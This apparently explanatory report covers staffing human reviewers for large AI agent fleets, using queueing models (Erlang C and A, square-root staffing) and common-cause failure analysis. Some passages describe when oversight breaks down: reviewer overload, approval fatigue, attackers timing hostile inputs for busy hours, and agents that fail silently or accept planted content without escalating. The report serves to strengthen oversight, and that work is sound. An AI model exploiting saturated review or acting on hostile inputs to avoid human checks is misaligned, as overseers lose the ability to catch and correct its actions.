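# Staffing human oversight of large AI agent fleets when many agents fail at once

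## How a few people supervise many AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model or another learned system, that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, placing orders or driving a car. Some companies run fleets of many agents or vehicles, usually on the same software. When an agent cannot continue alone, or a rule forbids it to, it sends an escalation, which is a request for a person to decide or advise before it takes the next step. In this report, a reviewer is anyone who answers escalations, including people with job titles such as remote assistant, operator or moderator.

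Operators usually choose the number of reviewers to suit ordinary days, which may leave too few when a large part of the fleet needs help at once. Suppose 14 reviewers oversee 1,000 agents. Each agent asks for help once every 10 hours on average, and each request takes a reviewer 6 minutes. The fleet sends about 100 requests an hour, which is 10 hours of work, so on average ten reviewers are busy and four are free. If one fault stops 300 of the agents in the same minute, the 14 reviewers have 30 hours of work waiting at once.

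### The path of one escalation

An agent escalates to a person when its software detects that it lacks the information to choose well, or when it reaches an action for which the operator's rules require a person, such as a payment above a set limit. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) uses the term "escalation policies" for the criteria that decide when an agent stops for human input. Frequent stops take time and attention, but an agent that seldom stops risks making errors that nobody can undo.

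The agent then pauses or works on parts of the task that do not depend on the answer. Its request waits in a queue with other agents' requests until a reviewer is free. The reviewer reads enough of the case to judge it and answers, and the agent acts on the answer.

A coding agent might fix a bug in a shop's checkout and then need to run a command that changes the live customer database. If the operator's rules require approval for this, the agent displays the command and stops. A reviewer reads it, perhaps checks the surrounding code, and approves, refuses or corrects it. Coding agents also stop for other reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%).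 It stopped to get missing passwords or access rights in 12% of cases and to get approval for an action in 11%. These shares are approximate because Claude classified the reasons.

A robotaxi follows the same process as the coding agent in the first example, except that the car can proceed without a reviewer's approval. Suppose it reaches an intersection where cones close the lane it was going to take and a worker is waving traffic through. The driving software cannot settle which way to go, so it sends a question to a reviewer, who looks at the scene and suggests a route. According to *Advice, not control*, by the robotaxi company Waymo, its driving system can use or reject such advice. Waymo puts the median one-way delay of the connection at about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad, so if a car waits for minutes, it is probably because no reviewer is free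 or the reviewer needs time to understand the scene.

An agent that has a question for a person may not need to pause. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. In its example, two coding agents have stopped to wait for the same person. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day; the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the model, an agent can instead search old records for the answer or do work that does not depend on it, and it can withdraw its question if a search succeeds before the person replies.

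Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work left can do better by asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. They also show that no ranking computed separately for each agent gives the best order of service, because the question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue. The more important result for staffing is that a shortage of human time shows only when agents run out of other work, because until then a slow answer does little harm. A robotaxi stopped at an intersection has no other work to do while it waits.

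### Watching, approving and answering

People supervise agents in three main ways. In continuous monitoring, a person watches the agent as it works and steps in if they see a problem. In action-by-action approval, the agent proposes each step and waits for a person to approve it. In help on request, the agent works alone until it asks a person for help.

Human effort grows with the number of agents when people watch every agent, with the number of actions when they approve every action, and with the number of problems when they help only on request. If 14 people tried to watch the 1,000 agents in the example fleet, they would have about 50 seconds an hour for each. If every agent took one action a minute and a reviewer needed only five seconds to approve it, approvals would keep more than 80 people busy without a break. Helping on request would take ten people. According to Foster, detailed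 supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not with hundreds.

Individual users also move away from approving each action as they gain experience. Claude Code requires approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off for a whole session. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the work, but in a different way. That is plausible, though the figures don't measure how closely anyone was watching.

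Robotaxi operators rely heavily on remote staff who help vehicles on request. Waymo's remote staff respond only when the driving system requests help and do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. This is how about 70 people on duty could serve 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. The arrangement depends on the agent detecting its own problems. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but the company warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. If an agent fails without detecting it, it sends no request, so adding reviewers who wait for requests does not help.

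### How developers handle several agents at once

Most of the evidence on how people supervise several agents comes from software development, where one person typically runs a handful. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted how many agents users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, ran at once during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% kept to one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so their usage may show where practice is heading, but it isn't typical today.

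Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can deliver. Consistent with this, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. *Fortune* published that article in October, when the situation was still unsettled, and Anthropic is an extreme case.

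Agents are left waiting partly because developers don't notice that they need help. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once. Running three was most common, and each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who had sent small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. They arranged windows so they could see every agent at a glance and watched for spinners to stop, but periodically found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. The signals they missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, which needed the fastest response.

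Long and colleagues then built a planning tool and a dashboard that flags agents that need attention, and tested them with 16 developers on short coding tasks. Participants completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and, on average, supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. Dashboards seem to help people find stuck agents much more than they help people decide what to do about them.

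Developers also leave much of their checking until the work is done. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result. Participants rarely watched in real time and talked most about reviewing results. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is because developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and agents have changed a lot since then. Still, the finding matters for staffing because a person can put off reviewing finished work until a quieter hour, while an agent that escalates a problem is waiting for a reply.

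*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents act too fast and at too great a scale for their overseers to keep up "oversight saturation", and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure slips through. One mechanism is "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

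A control room has one advantage over a developer with five agents, which is that any free reviewer can take the fleet's next request, while the developer has to handle every request alone. When requests arrive unevenly during an hour, 14 people who share one queue handle them much better than 14 people with 71 agents each.

### Arrivals, backlogs and deadlines

Four quantities describe such a queue. The arrival rate is the number of escalations that reach it in a given time, 100 an hour in the example. The handling time is how long a reviewer spends on one escalation, including the time to understand the case, here 6 minutes. The capacity is the most escalations the reviewers can finish in a given time, 140 an hour for 14 reviewers. The backlog is the number of escalations waiting for a reviewer, and it grows when escalations arrive faster than reviewers can finish them.

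The response deadline is the time within which an answer is still useful, and it varies widely. A coding agent that asks about a time zone late in the evening may lose nothing by waiting until morning, while a car blocking an intersection needs an answer within minutes at most. An answer that misses the deadline takes as much of the reviewer's time as one that meets it, but doesn't help the agent.

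### Two assumptions behind the staffing

The example's comfortable margin depends on two assumptions. The first is that escalations are rare. One reviewer can serve 71 agents only because each agent asks once in 10 hours. Developers who work closely with their agents are interrupted more often. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed ran five or six agents at a time and was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. If each answer takes six minutes, five agents that each ask every half hour fill one person's whole day.

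The second assumption is that agents' requests are independent, meaning that learning one agent has asked doesn't change the chance that another will. If it does change that chance, the requests are correlated. Correlation is dangerous for staffing when one agent's request means others are more likely to ask too.

Suppose two agents each ask for help once in 10 hours, so each has about a 1 in 100 chance of asking in any given six minutes. If they are independent, both ask in the same six-minute interval about once in 10,000 intervals. If instead both ask only when a login service they share goes down, and it goes down in 1 interval out of 100, then both ask in 1 interval out of 100. That is a hundred times as often, even though each agent still asks at the same rate.

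The difference is larger with 1,000 agents. If they are all independent, they send 10 requests per interval on average, and between 3 and 20 in more than 99 intervals out of 100. If they all depend on the one login service, they send no requests in 99 intervals out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining one, which also averages 10 per interval. Fourteen reviewers cope well with the first fleet, but with the second they sit idle most of the time and then face 100 hours of work.

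Researchers often assume that agents are independent because this keeps the mathematics manageable. In the model of Wang and colleagues, one agent's ability to find its missing information doesn't affect another's, so agents interfere with each other only by competing for the person they share. Their proposed rule for sharing that person came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a manager with four unrelated purchases under way, but it is much harder to defend for 1,000 copies of the same software that read the same records and log in through the same service.

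Real fleets fall between the two extremes. Most requests are unrelated, but occasionally many share a cause. The danger is hard to see in an operator's own records because such an event barely changes the yearly total. The example fleet sends about 876,000 requests a year, and a single fault that stops 300 agents at once adds 300, or roughly 0.03%.

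## How many reviewers are needed when requests are independent

If agents' requests are independent, an operator can calculate how many reviewers to put on duty. The method goes back to the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked out in the early twentieth century how many lines a telephone exchange needed. Call centers still use it. The operator needs to know how often requests arrive and how long each takes to handle, and must decide how long a wait is acceptable. For the example fleet of 1,000 agents, 14 reviewers is a reasonable number.

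### From load to waiting time

The calculation assumes that requests form a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive one at a time, at a steady average rate, and that the number in one period doesn't affect the number in the next. A large fleet of independent agents comes close to this pattern because each agent contributes only a tiny share of the requests. An agent that is waiting for help can't ask again, but on an ordinary day only about ten of the 1,000 agents are waiting, so the rate barely changes. When a shared fault occurs, requests no longer arrive one at a time. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) study how to staff remote support for driverless vehicles when requests arrive in batches in *Beyond Safety Drivers*.

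If λ is the arrival rate and μ is the number of requests one reviewer can finish in an hour, the offered load is a = λ/μ, here 100/10 = 10. This is the average number of reviewers at work. With c reviewers on duty, each is busy a/c of the time. This share is called the utilization, and it is 71% with 14 reviewers. With ten or fewer, the backlog grows without limit, because reviewers can never make up the time they lose when the queue is empty.

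Eleven reviewers could keep up on average. An operator needs more because requests bunch by chance, and the right margin depends on how often they do. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) sets out the standard formulas, which come from counting the requests in the system, both waiting and in progress. Over a long period, this count rises from 5 to 6 as often as it falls from 6 to 5. It rises at a rate of 100 an hour when it is 5, and falls at a rate of 60 an hour when it is 6, because six reviewers are then at work. The system therefore spends 100/60 times as long at 6 as at 5. The same comparison applies to every pair of neighboring counts, except that above 14 the count falls at 140 an hour however long the queue is.

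Adding up the share of time at 14 or above gives the Erlang C formula, which is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy:

C = X / (S + X)

Here X = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a), and S is the sum of a^k / k! for k from 0 to c − 1. With a = 10 and c = 14, X is about 4,015 and S is about 19,041, so C is 0.174, which means about 17% of requests have to wait.

While all 14 reviewers are busy, they finish 140 requests an hour and 100 new ones arrive. Requests that have to wait are delayed by an average of 1/(cμ − λ), which is 1/40 of an hour, or 90 seconds. Only 17% of requests wait, so the mean wait over all requests is C/(cμ − λ), or about 16 seconds. The probability of waiting longer than a time T is C × e^(−(cμ − λ)T), which for three minutes is 0.174 × e^(−2), or about 2.4%. The fleet sends 2,400 requests a day, so roughly 57 of them wait more than three minutes.

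| Reviewers on duty | Utilization | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Waits over 3 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 246 s | 41% |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 81 s | 17% |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 34 s | 6% |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 16 s | 2.4% |
| 15 | 67% | 10% | 7 s | 0.8% |
| 16 | 63% | 6% | 3 s | 0.3% |

Cutting the number of reviewers from 14 to 11 reduces staff by about a fifth but makes the mean wait nearly 16 times as long. The reduction is tempting because keeping 14 people on duty around the clock takes about 59 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

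Erlang C also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are several times the average. If the long cases are more extreme, waits grow even when the average handling time stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team of reviewers as a single server and use a classical result in which the mean wait is proportional to (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its mean. For an exponential distribution, v is 1. Suppose instead that nine requests in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 42. The mean would still be six minutes, but v would be 4. Applying this factor to 14 reviewers, a common approximation, raises the 16-second wait to about 40 seconds.

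Bartolucci and Vivo worry about this effect because AI can cause it. In their example, AI help cuts the average task from 60 minutes of human time to 51, but errors the reviewer misses require long repairs later. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. AI shortens the queue only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the team is then so near its limit that saving nine minutes per task outweighs the extra variation in handling times. If AI saved only a minute or two per task and handling times varied just as much, it would still lengthen the queue at that load.

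### Pooling and the square-root rule

Fourteen reviewers do well in the example partly because they share one queue. If each answered only their own 71 agents, utilization would be the same, but 71% of requests would wait and the mean wait would be 15 minutes instead of 16 seconds. Two teams of seven, each with 500 agents, would have a mean wait of about 58 seconds. As van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain, with separate queues one reviewer can sit idle while requests wait for another, which can't happen with a shared queue. The gain depends on every reviewer being able to answer every request. If only three of the 14 may approve payments, payment requests effectively wait for a team of three.

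Pooling also lets a larger fleet manage with proportionally fewer reviewers. If a free reviewer were always available, the number at work would vary around a with a standard deviation of √a. That is about 3 when the average is 10, and 10 when the average is 100. Ten times the load brings only about three times the random variation, so the number of spare reviewers can grow more slowly than the fleet. Square-root staffing turns this into a rule:

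c = a + β√a

The operator chooses β, and a higher value means less waiting. According to *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017), Erlang studied this staffing method before Halfin and Whitt formalized it. They proved in 1981 that, as the load grows, only this method makes the share of requests that wait settle strictly between 0 and 1. If the operator instead keeps a fixed number of spare reviewers, almost every request waits once the load is large enough, while keeping a fixed percentage spare nearly eliminates waiting but leaves many reviewers idle.

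In the example, 14 reviewers for a load of 10 gives a β of 4/√10, or about 1.26. A fleet of 10,000 such agents sends 1,000 requests an hour, so the load a is 100 and the rule gives 100 + 1.26 × 10, or about 113 reviewers. Each reviewer then covers 88 agents instead of 71. The table compares this with keeping four spare reviewers and with multiplying the team by ten.

| Reviewers for 10,000 agents | How the operator chose the number | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Waits over 3 minutes |
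| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 104 | Four spare, as before | 59% | 53 s | 8% |
| 113 | Square-root rule | 14% | 4 s | 0.02% |
| 140 | 40% spare, as before | 0.01% | Almost none | Almost none |

With 113 reviewers, the share of requests that wait is close to the original 17%, and the waits are much shorter. An operator who cares only about the three-minute limit could use only 106 reviewers, or 94 agents per reviewer, and about 2.2% of requests would miss the limit.

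These savings come from keeping proportionally less spare capacity. The team of 14 can handle 40% more than its usual load before it falls behind, while the team of 113 can handle 13% more and a team of 106 only 6%. The smaller margin is reasonable if requests are independent, because the large fleet then sends 1,000 requests an hour, give or take about 32, and seldom exceeds the 1,130 that 113 reviewers can finish. If demand varies more than a Poisson process does, the margin is too thin, and *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) devotes a chapter to adapting the square-root rule to such demand. An operator that follows the unadjusted rule as its fleet grows will look more efficient every year, but its spare capacity will shrink as a share of its load.

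### Requests that give up waiting

In Erlang C, every request waits until a reviewer answers it. Some agents won't wait that long, because their software cancels the action or takes a safer course after a while. The Erlang A model therefore gives each waiting request a random time limit, called its patience, after which it leaves the queue. *Transient analysis of the Erlang A model* (2014) examines a version in which patience is exponentially distributed with mean 1/η. When the system holds j requests and j > c, the count falls at a rate of cμ + (j − c)η instead of cμ. If η is zero, no request leaves unanswered and the model becomes Erlang C again.

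Queues shorten a lot when even a small share of requests time out, because the timeouts tend to happen when the queue is longest. If requests in the example fleet have an average time limit of six minutes, just under 2% expire unanswered, and the mean wait falls from 16 seconds to 7. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a similar result for a busy call center, where 3.1% of callers hung up and the average time to answer fell from 8.8 seconds to 3.7.

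These better figures can mislead an operator, since a request that leaves the queue may still need an answer. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of phone lines for the American food assistance program SNAP, finds that Erlang A underestimates the staff needed there because it assumes that callers who hang up never call back. The study of emergency calls reports an estimate that 85% of callers who get a busy signal redial immediately. Developers can program software to retry even more persistently than people do. Erlang A therefore suits agents that can finish or drop the task without a person, and Erlang C is safer for other agents.

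### Effective oversight as a waiting time

Researchers have begun to apply these formulas to people who oversee AI. The application closest to a fleet of agents is in *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules while an agent runs. Some rules block an action, some penalize it, and some suspend it until a person decides. In the worked example, a purchasing agent must wait for a manager's decision before placing an order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if no manager answers within 600 seconds.

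Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Besanson argues that, whatever the law strictly demands, oversight can only be effective if someone is available when an escalation arrives, which makes human involvement "a measurable property of the queueing system". To test this, Besanson calculates the mean wait with Erlang C and compares it with the action's reversibility window, the time in which someone can still undo the action without extra cost. If the mean wait is longer than the window, oversight fails even if the reviewers keep up with the load. Besanson requires the system to refuse any action that nobody reviews in time, because approving it by default would remove oversight exactly when reviewers are overloaded.

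This test is useful because an operator can fail it, but the mean wait is too lenient a measure. With 11 reviewers, the example fleet has a mean wait of about four minutes, well within the 600-second window. Under Erlang C, however, 13% of requests wait longer than the window allows. Fewer would time out in practice, because refused requests leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. Allowing for that, about 1.3% of requests time out, so about 32 a day are refused for lack of a reviewer. Whether that is acceptable depends on the actions under review, but an operator should set its target for the share of requests that time out rather than for the mean wait.

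Besanson also points out that nobody can write the escalation rules without knowing the staffing, because stricter rules produce more escalations and waits rise steeply as utilization nears 100%. An agent that takes the rules into account when it plans will propose fewer actions that need a person. If this halved escalations in the example fleet, eight reviewers would give roughly the service that 14 gave before. Besanson also suggests shortening a slow queue by tightening the rules so that agents escalate earlier. This is harder to defend, because it helps only if the time gained outweighs the longer queue caused by the extra requests.

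Besanson defines the escalation rate per agent and puts it directly into the queue formula, although the queue receives requests from the whole fleet. A single agent in the example sends 0.1 requests an hour, which would occupy 14 reviewers for 0.07% of their time. The operator must multiply the rate by 1,000 to get the true figure of 71%, and treat the total as a Poisson process, which is valid only if the agents send requests independently.

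Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies the same scaling to all driving in the United States. Using Erlang C, and assuming that an automated vehicle needs five minutes of help once in 397 hours, Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support it, with only about 2,400 at work on average. The assistance rate comes from Waymo's 2018 test driving in California, so the total is dated. The scaling stops working if too many vehicles ask for help at once. Around 147,000 are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, far more than the whole national workforce could help together.

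### Reviewing less when the queue is long

Some models limit the queue by sending less work to people. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a classifier that passes uncertain cases to a team of experts, modelled as an Erlang C queue. When the experts reach capacity, the system accepts a higher error rate so that it passes on fewer cases. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, escalate tasks whose risk score is above a threshold, and prove that the best threshold rises as the backlog grows. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly conclude that it is rational for reviewers under load to check fewer cases, and to check them less thoroughly, because each minute spent on one case delays all the others.

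Reviewing less makes sense if the backlog is due to chance, but if a fault in the AI caused it, the cases that skip review are worse than usual. In one illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, risky outputs become more common and the workload rises, so reviewers check only outputs with at least a 33% chance of error, up from 11%.

Wang and Rachev model an AI that can switch from a normal state to a degraded one, in which the same risk score means a higher expected loss from error for every task. The best threshold for sending tasks to reviewers then falls, so reviewers get more tasks, but the growing backlog pushes it back up. When task arrivals and degradation are high enough in combination, no threshold can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

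Of these models, this one comes closest to representing common causes, because it includes a shared state. Even so, tasks arrive as a Poisson process, and each draws its risk score independently. The classifier model multiplies the arrival rate by the average share of uncertain cases, which treats uncertainty in one case as unrelated to uncertainty in others. Bartolucci and Vivo also use Poisson arrivals for most of their results. For irregular arrivals, they mention a correction called Kingman's approximation, which allows the gaps between arrivals to vary more but still treats each gap as independent of the others.

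### A simulation of mixed software teams

In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) simulates teams of developers and AI agents week by week and searches for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios. Teams with highly capable agents usually cost less than teams of people alone, but weaker agents don't consistently save money. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers in the lowest-cost teams spend 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs. Bugs that reach customers are the largest cost, and 61% of the spending on agents goes toward finding bugs.

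Developers in the simulation answer escalations only after they have talked to one another, monitored their agents and reviewed design proposals. Monitoring takes 2.5 hours a week per agent unless good documentation reduces it. Without that reduction, a developer with a 40-hour week could monitor at most 16 agents, even with no other work. Unanswered escalations slow the agents down and cause them to make more mistakes and escalate more often, so a backlog can cause its own growth, which none of the Erlang formulas account for.

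Herbold found no data on how long a developer needs to resolve an escalation, and assumed one, two or four hours depending on skill. This time affects staffing more than any refinement of the queue formulas would. If each request in the example fleet took two hours instead of six minutes, the offered load would be 200, and the square-root rule would give about 218 reviewers instead of 14.

The number of new escalations each week is drawn from a Poisson distribution whose average depends on how much work the agents completed. Accumulated problems in the code and unanswered requests raise that average for all agents, but never quite double it. The simulation also runs in one-week steps, so it cannot represent 300 agents stopping in the same minute.

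## Why many agents fail at the same time

A common-mode failure occurs when many agents fail from one shared cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides on reliability engineering by Rausand and Lundteigen, splits the shared cause into a root cause, such as a design error or a power cut, and a coupling factor that exposes several units to it, such as the same software, procedures or location. Safety engineers try to limit the coupling factors between backup devices. A fleet of 1,000 identical agents has nearly all of them, because running copies of one program is what makes a large fleet cheap.

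Many agents in a large fleet fail at the same time mainly because of faults in their shared model or software, outside shocks that put every agent in the same unfamiliar situation, or hostile inputs. These causes differ in how fast escalations arrive and whether the agents recover without help.

### A fault in the shared model or software

Many agents call a model that runs on a provider's servers, so a fault there can reach all of them within seconds. One such outage began at 14:00 UTC on September 29, 2026, according to *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (Claude Status, 2026), an incident log on Anthropic's status page. Anthropic posted its first notice at 14:21 and brought the errors under control at 14:36. A second problem then kept many users from signing in or starting new Claude Code sessions, and most services were working again by 14:59.

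When an agent's call to the model fails, its software typically retries a few times, then stops or escalates. Agents that call the model every few seconds would all reach that point within a minute or two, well before the provider's first notice about the failure. If all 1,000 agents in the example fleet escalated, reviewers would receive 100 hours of work, even though they cannot repair the provider's servers.

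Most agents can resume once the service returns, but some will still need a person's help. Anthropic warned that some messages sent during the outage might not have been saved, so an agent could restart with part of its record missing. It also asked signed-in users not to sign out. An agent whose software responds to errors by signing out and back in would have lost access.

When one provider fails, a second may also be unavailable. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) describes user reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all not working on September 3, 2026. The timing doesn't prove a common cause. Users who leave a failed service could plausibly overload the next one, which would make a backup least reliable when many operators need it.

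Some faults make the model worse without stopping it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. From August 5, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

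About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation were then likely to go there too, so an agent could do a whole task with a degraded model. The agents could not correct this themselves. Anthropic began deploying a routing fix on September 4 and dealt with the other two bugs mainly by undoing recent changes.

### An outside shock

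An outside shock is a change in the world that developers did not prepare their software for. The software may still be working as they intended. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, left Waymo's robotaxis facing dark traffic lights all over the city. For office agents, the shock might be a bank closing unexpectedly or a supplier redesigning its ordering site.

Escalations then arrive as fast as agents run into the change. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 agents order from that supplier, each visits the site about once an hour at random times, and none can use the new form. About 48 of them get stuck in the first six minutes and 316 in the first hour, on top of the usual 100 requests an hour. Requests build up more slowly than in a provider outage, when all the agents may ask for help within a minute or two, so an attentive operator has a little time to notice that the requests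 are alike.

Agents recover without help if the shock is temporary and they can safely wait for it to end. If the change is permanent, each agent stays stuck until someone tells it what to do. Answering one agent doesn't help the other 499 unless the operator has built a way to share the answer with them.

### A hostile input

An attacker can place the same harmful or confusing content where many agents will read it. The content spreads as fast as the attacker distributes it and the agents read it, until someone blocks the source. Agents that recognize it as suspicious may all escalate, while agents that accept it continue without asking anyone.

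For staffing, an attack differs from the other causes because the attacker chooses when it happens. Software faults and outside shocks occur regardless of how many reviewers are on duty, but an attacker may wait for a holiday night or for an outage that already has the reviewers busy. An operator who has seen one attack a year cannot conclude that the chance of one in a given hour is 1 in 8,760, because attacks may be most likely in the hours with the fewest free reviewers.

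### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to describe how much of a unit's failure rate it shares with others. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits each unit's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The factor β is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause. Under the model's assumptions, any such cause makes every unit in the group fail.

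In the example fleet, each agent escalates 0.1 times an hour. If β is 1%, 0.099 of those escalations have independent causes and 0.001 have a shared cause. The 1,000 agents then send 99 independent requests an hour, and once in 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, they all escalate at once. The average is 100 requests an hour for any value of β.

| β | Independent requests an hour | Average time between shared failures |
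| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 14 months |
| 0.5% | 99.5 | 12 weeks |
| 1% | 99 | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 90 | 4 days |

IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, has a checklist for estimating β. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, it gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of safety systems and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. These figures rest largely on expert judgment about hardware, so they are a weak guide to AI agents. Still, they suggest that β is very unlikely to be zero for 1,000 copies of one program, although the standard staffing formulas assume it is.

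In this model, shared causes also limit how much backups help. Suppose an error causes harm only if both an agent and a second agent that checks it fail, and each fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. With a β of 10%, both fail for separate reasons in 0.0081% of cases and for a shared reason in 0.1%, or about once in 925 cases in total. Adding a third agent would reduce this only to about once in 1,000, because the shared cause would make all three fail.

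Assuming that every unit fails is often too pessimistic. The binomial failure rate model, which Rausand and Lundteigen also describe, assumes instead that shocks arrive at a rate ν and that each unit fails with probability p in each shock. Each unit's total failure rate is its independent rate plus pν. If p is 0.3 and shared causes still account for 1% of escalations, a shock hits the example fleet about every 12 days and stops around 300 agents. These events are smaller but more frequent than in the beta-factor model, and each still creates 30 hours of work.

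Estimating ν is the difficult part because the operator also has to count shocks that caused no failures. For a fleet, this means recording the updates, outages and unusual situations that caused or nearly caused failures.

*Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for analysts, says that nuclear plants have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with more detailed ones, but that it can still be useful when data are scarce. The commission's own models use past events to estimate how often exactly one, two, three or more units fail together. That works for a handful of pumps or generators, but large groups have too little operating history. A fleet of 1,000 agents whose software changes every few weeks is a much harder case, so a rough estimate of β may be the best an operator can do at first.

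### Do separately written programs fail independently?

If copies of one program fail together, an obvious remedy is to have different people write the program separately. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several such versions run on the same input and the system uses the majority answer. N versions cost about N times as much as one, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with many versions again because language models write them cheaply.

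The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

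Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and checked their output against a program already tested on several million. Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

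About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Two of the resulting programs failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

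Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. For example, suppose two programmers each write a program without influencing each other. One case in 100 is hard, and each program fails on half of the hard cases and on no others. Each program then fails 0.5% of the time. Both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, or 0.25% of all cases, which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent.

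Knight and Leveson's critics were mainly Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the students who wrote the programs had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a better-run experiment had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' studies that had reported failure rates, and that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests.

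The better-run experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether programs failed on the same inputs. Programs can fail on the same input without sharing identical faults, and many of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs looked unrelated. A NASA team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument on this question.

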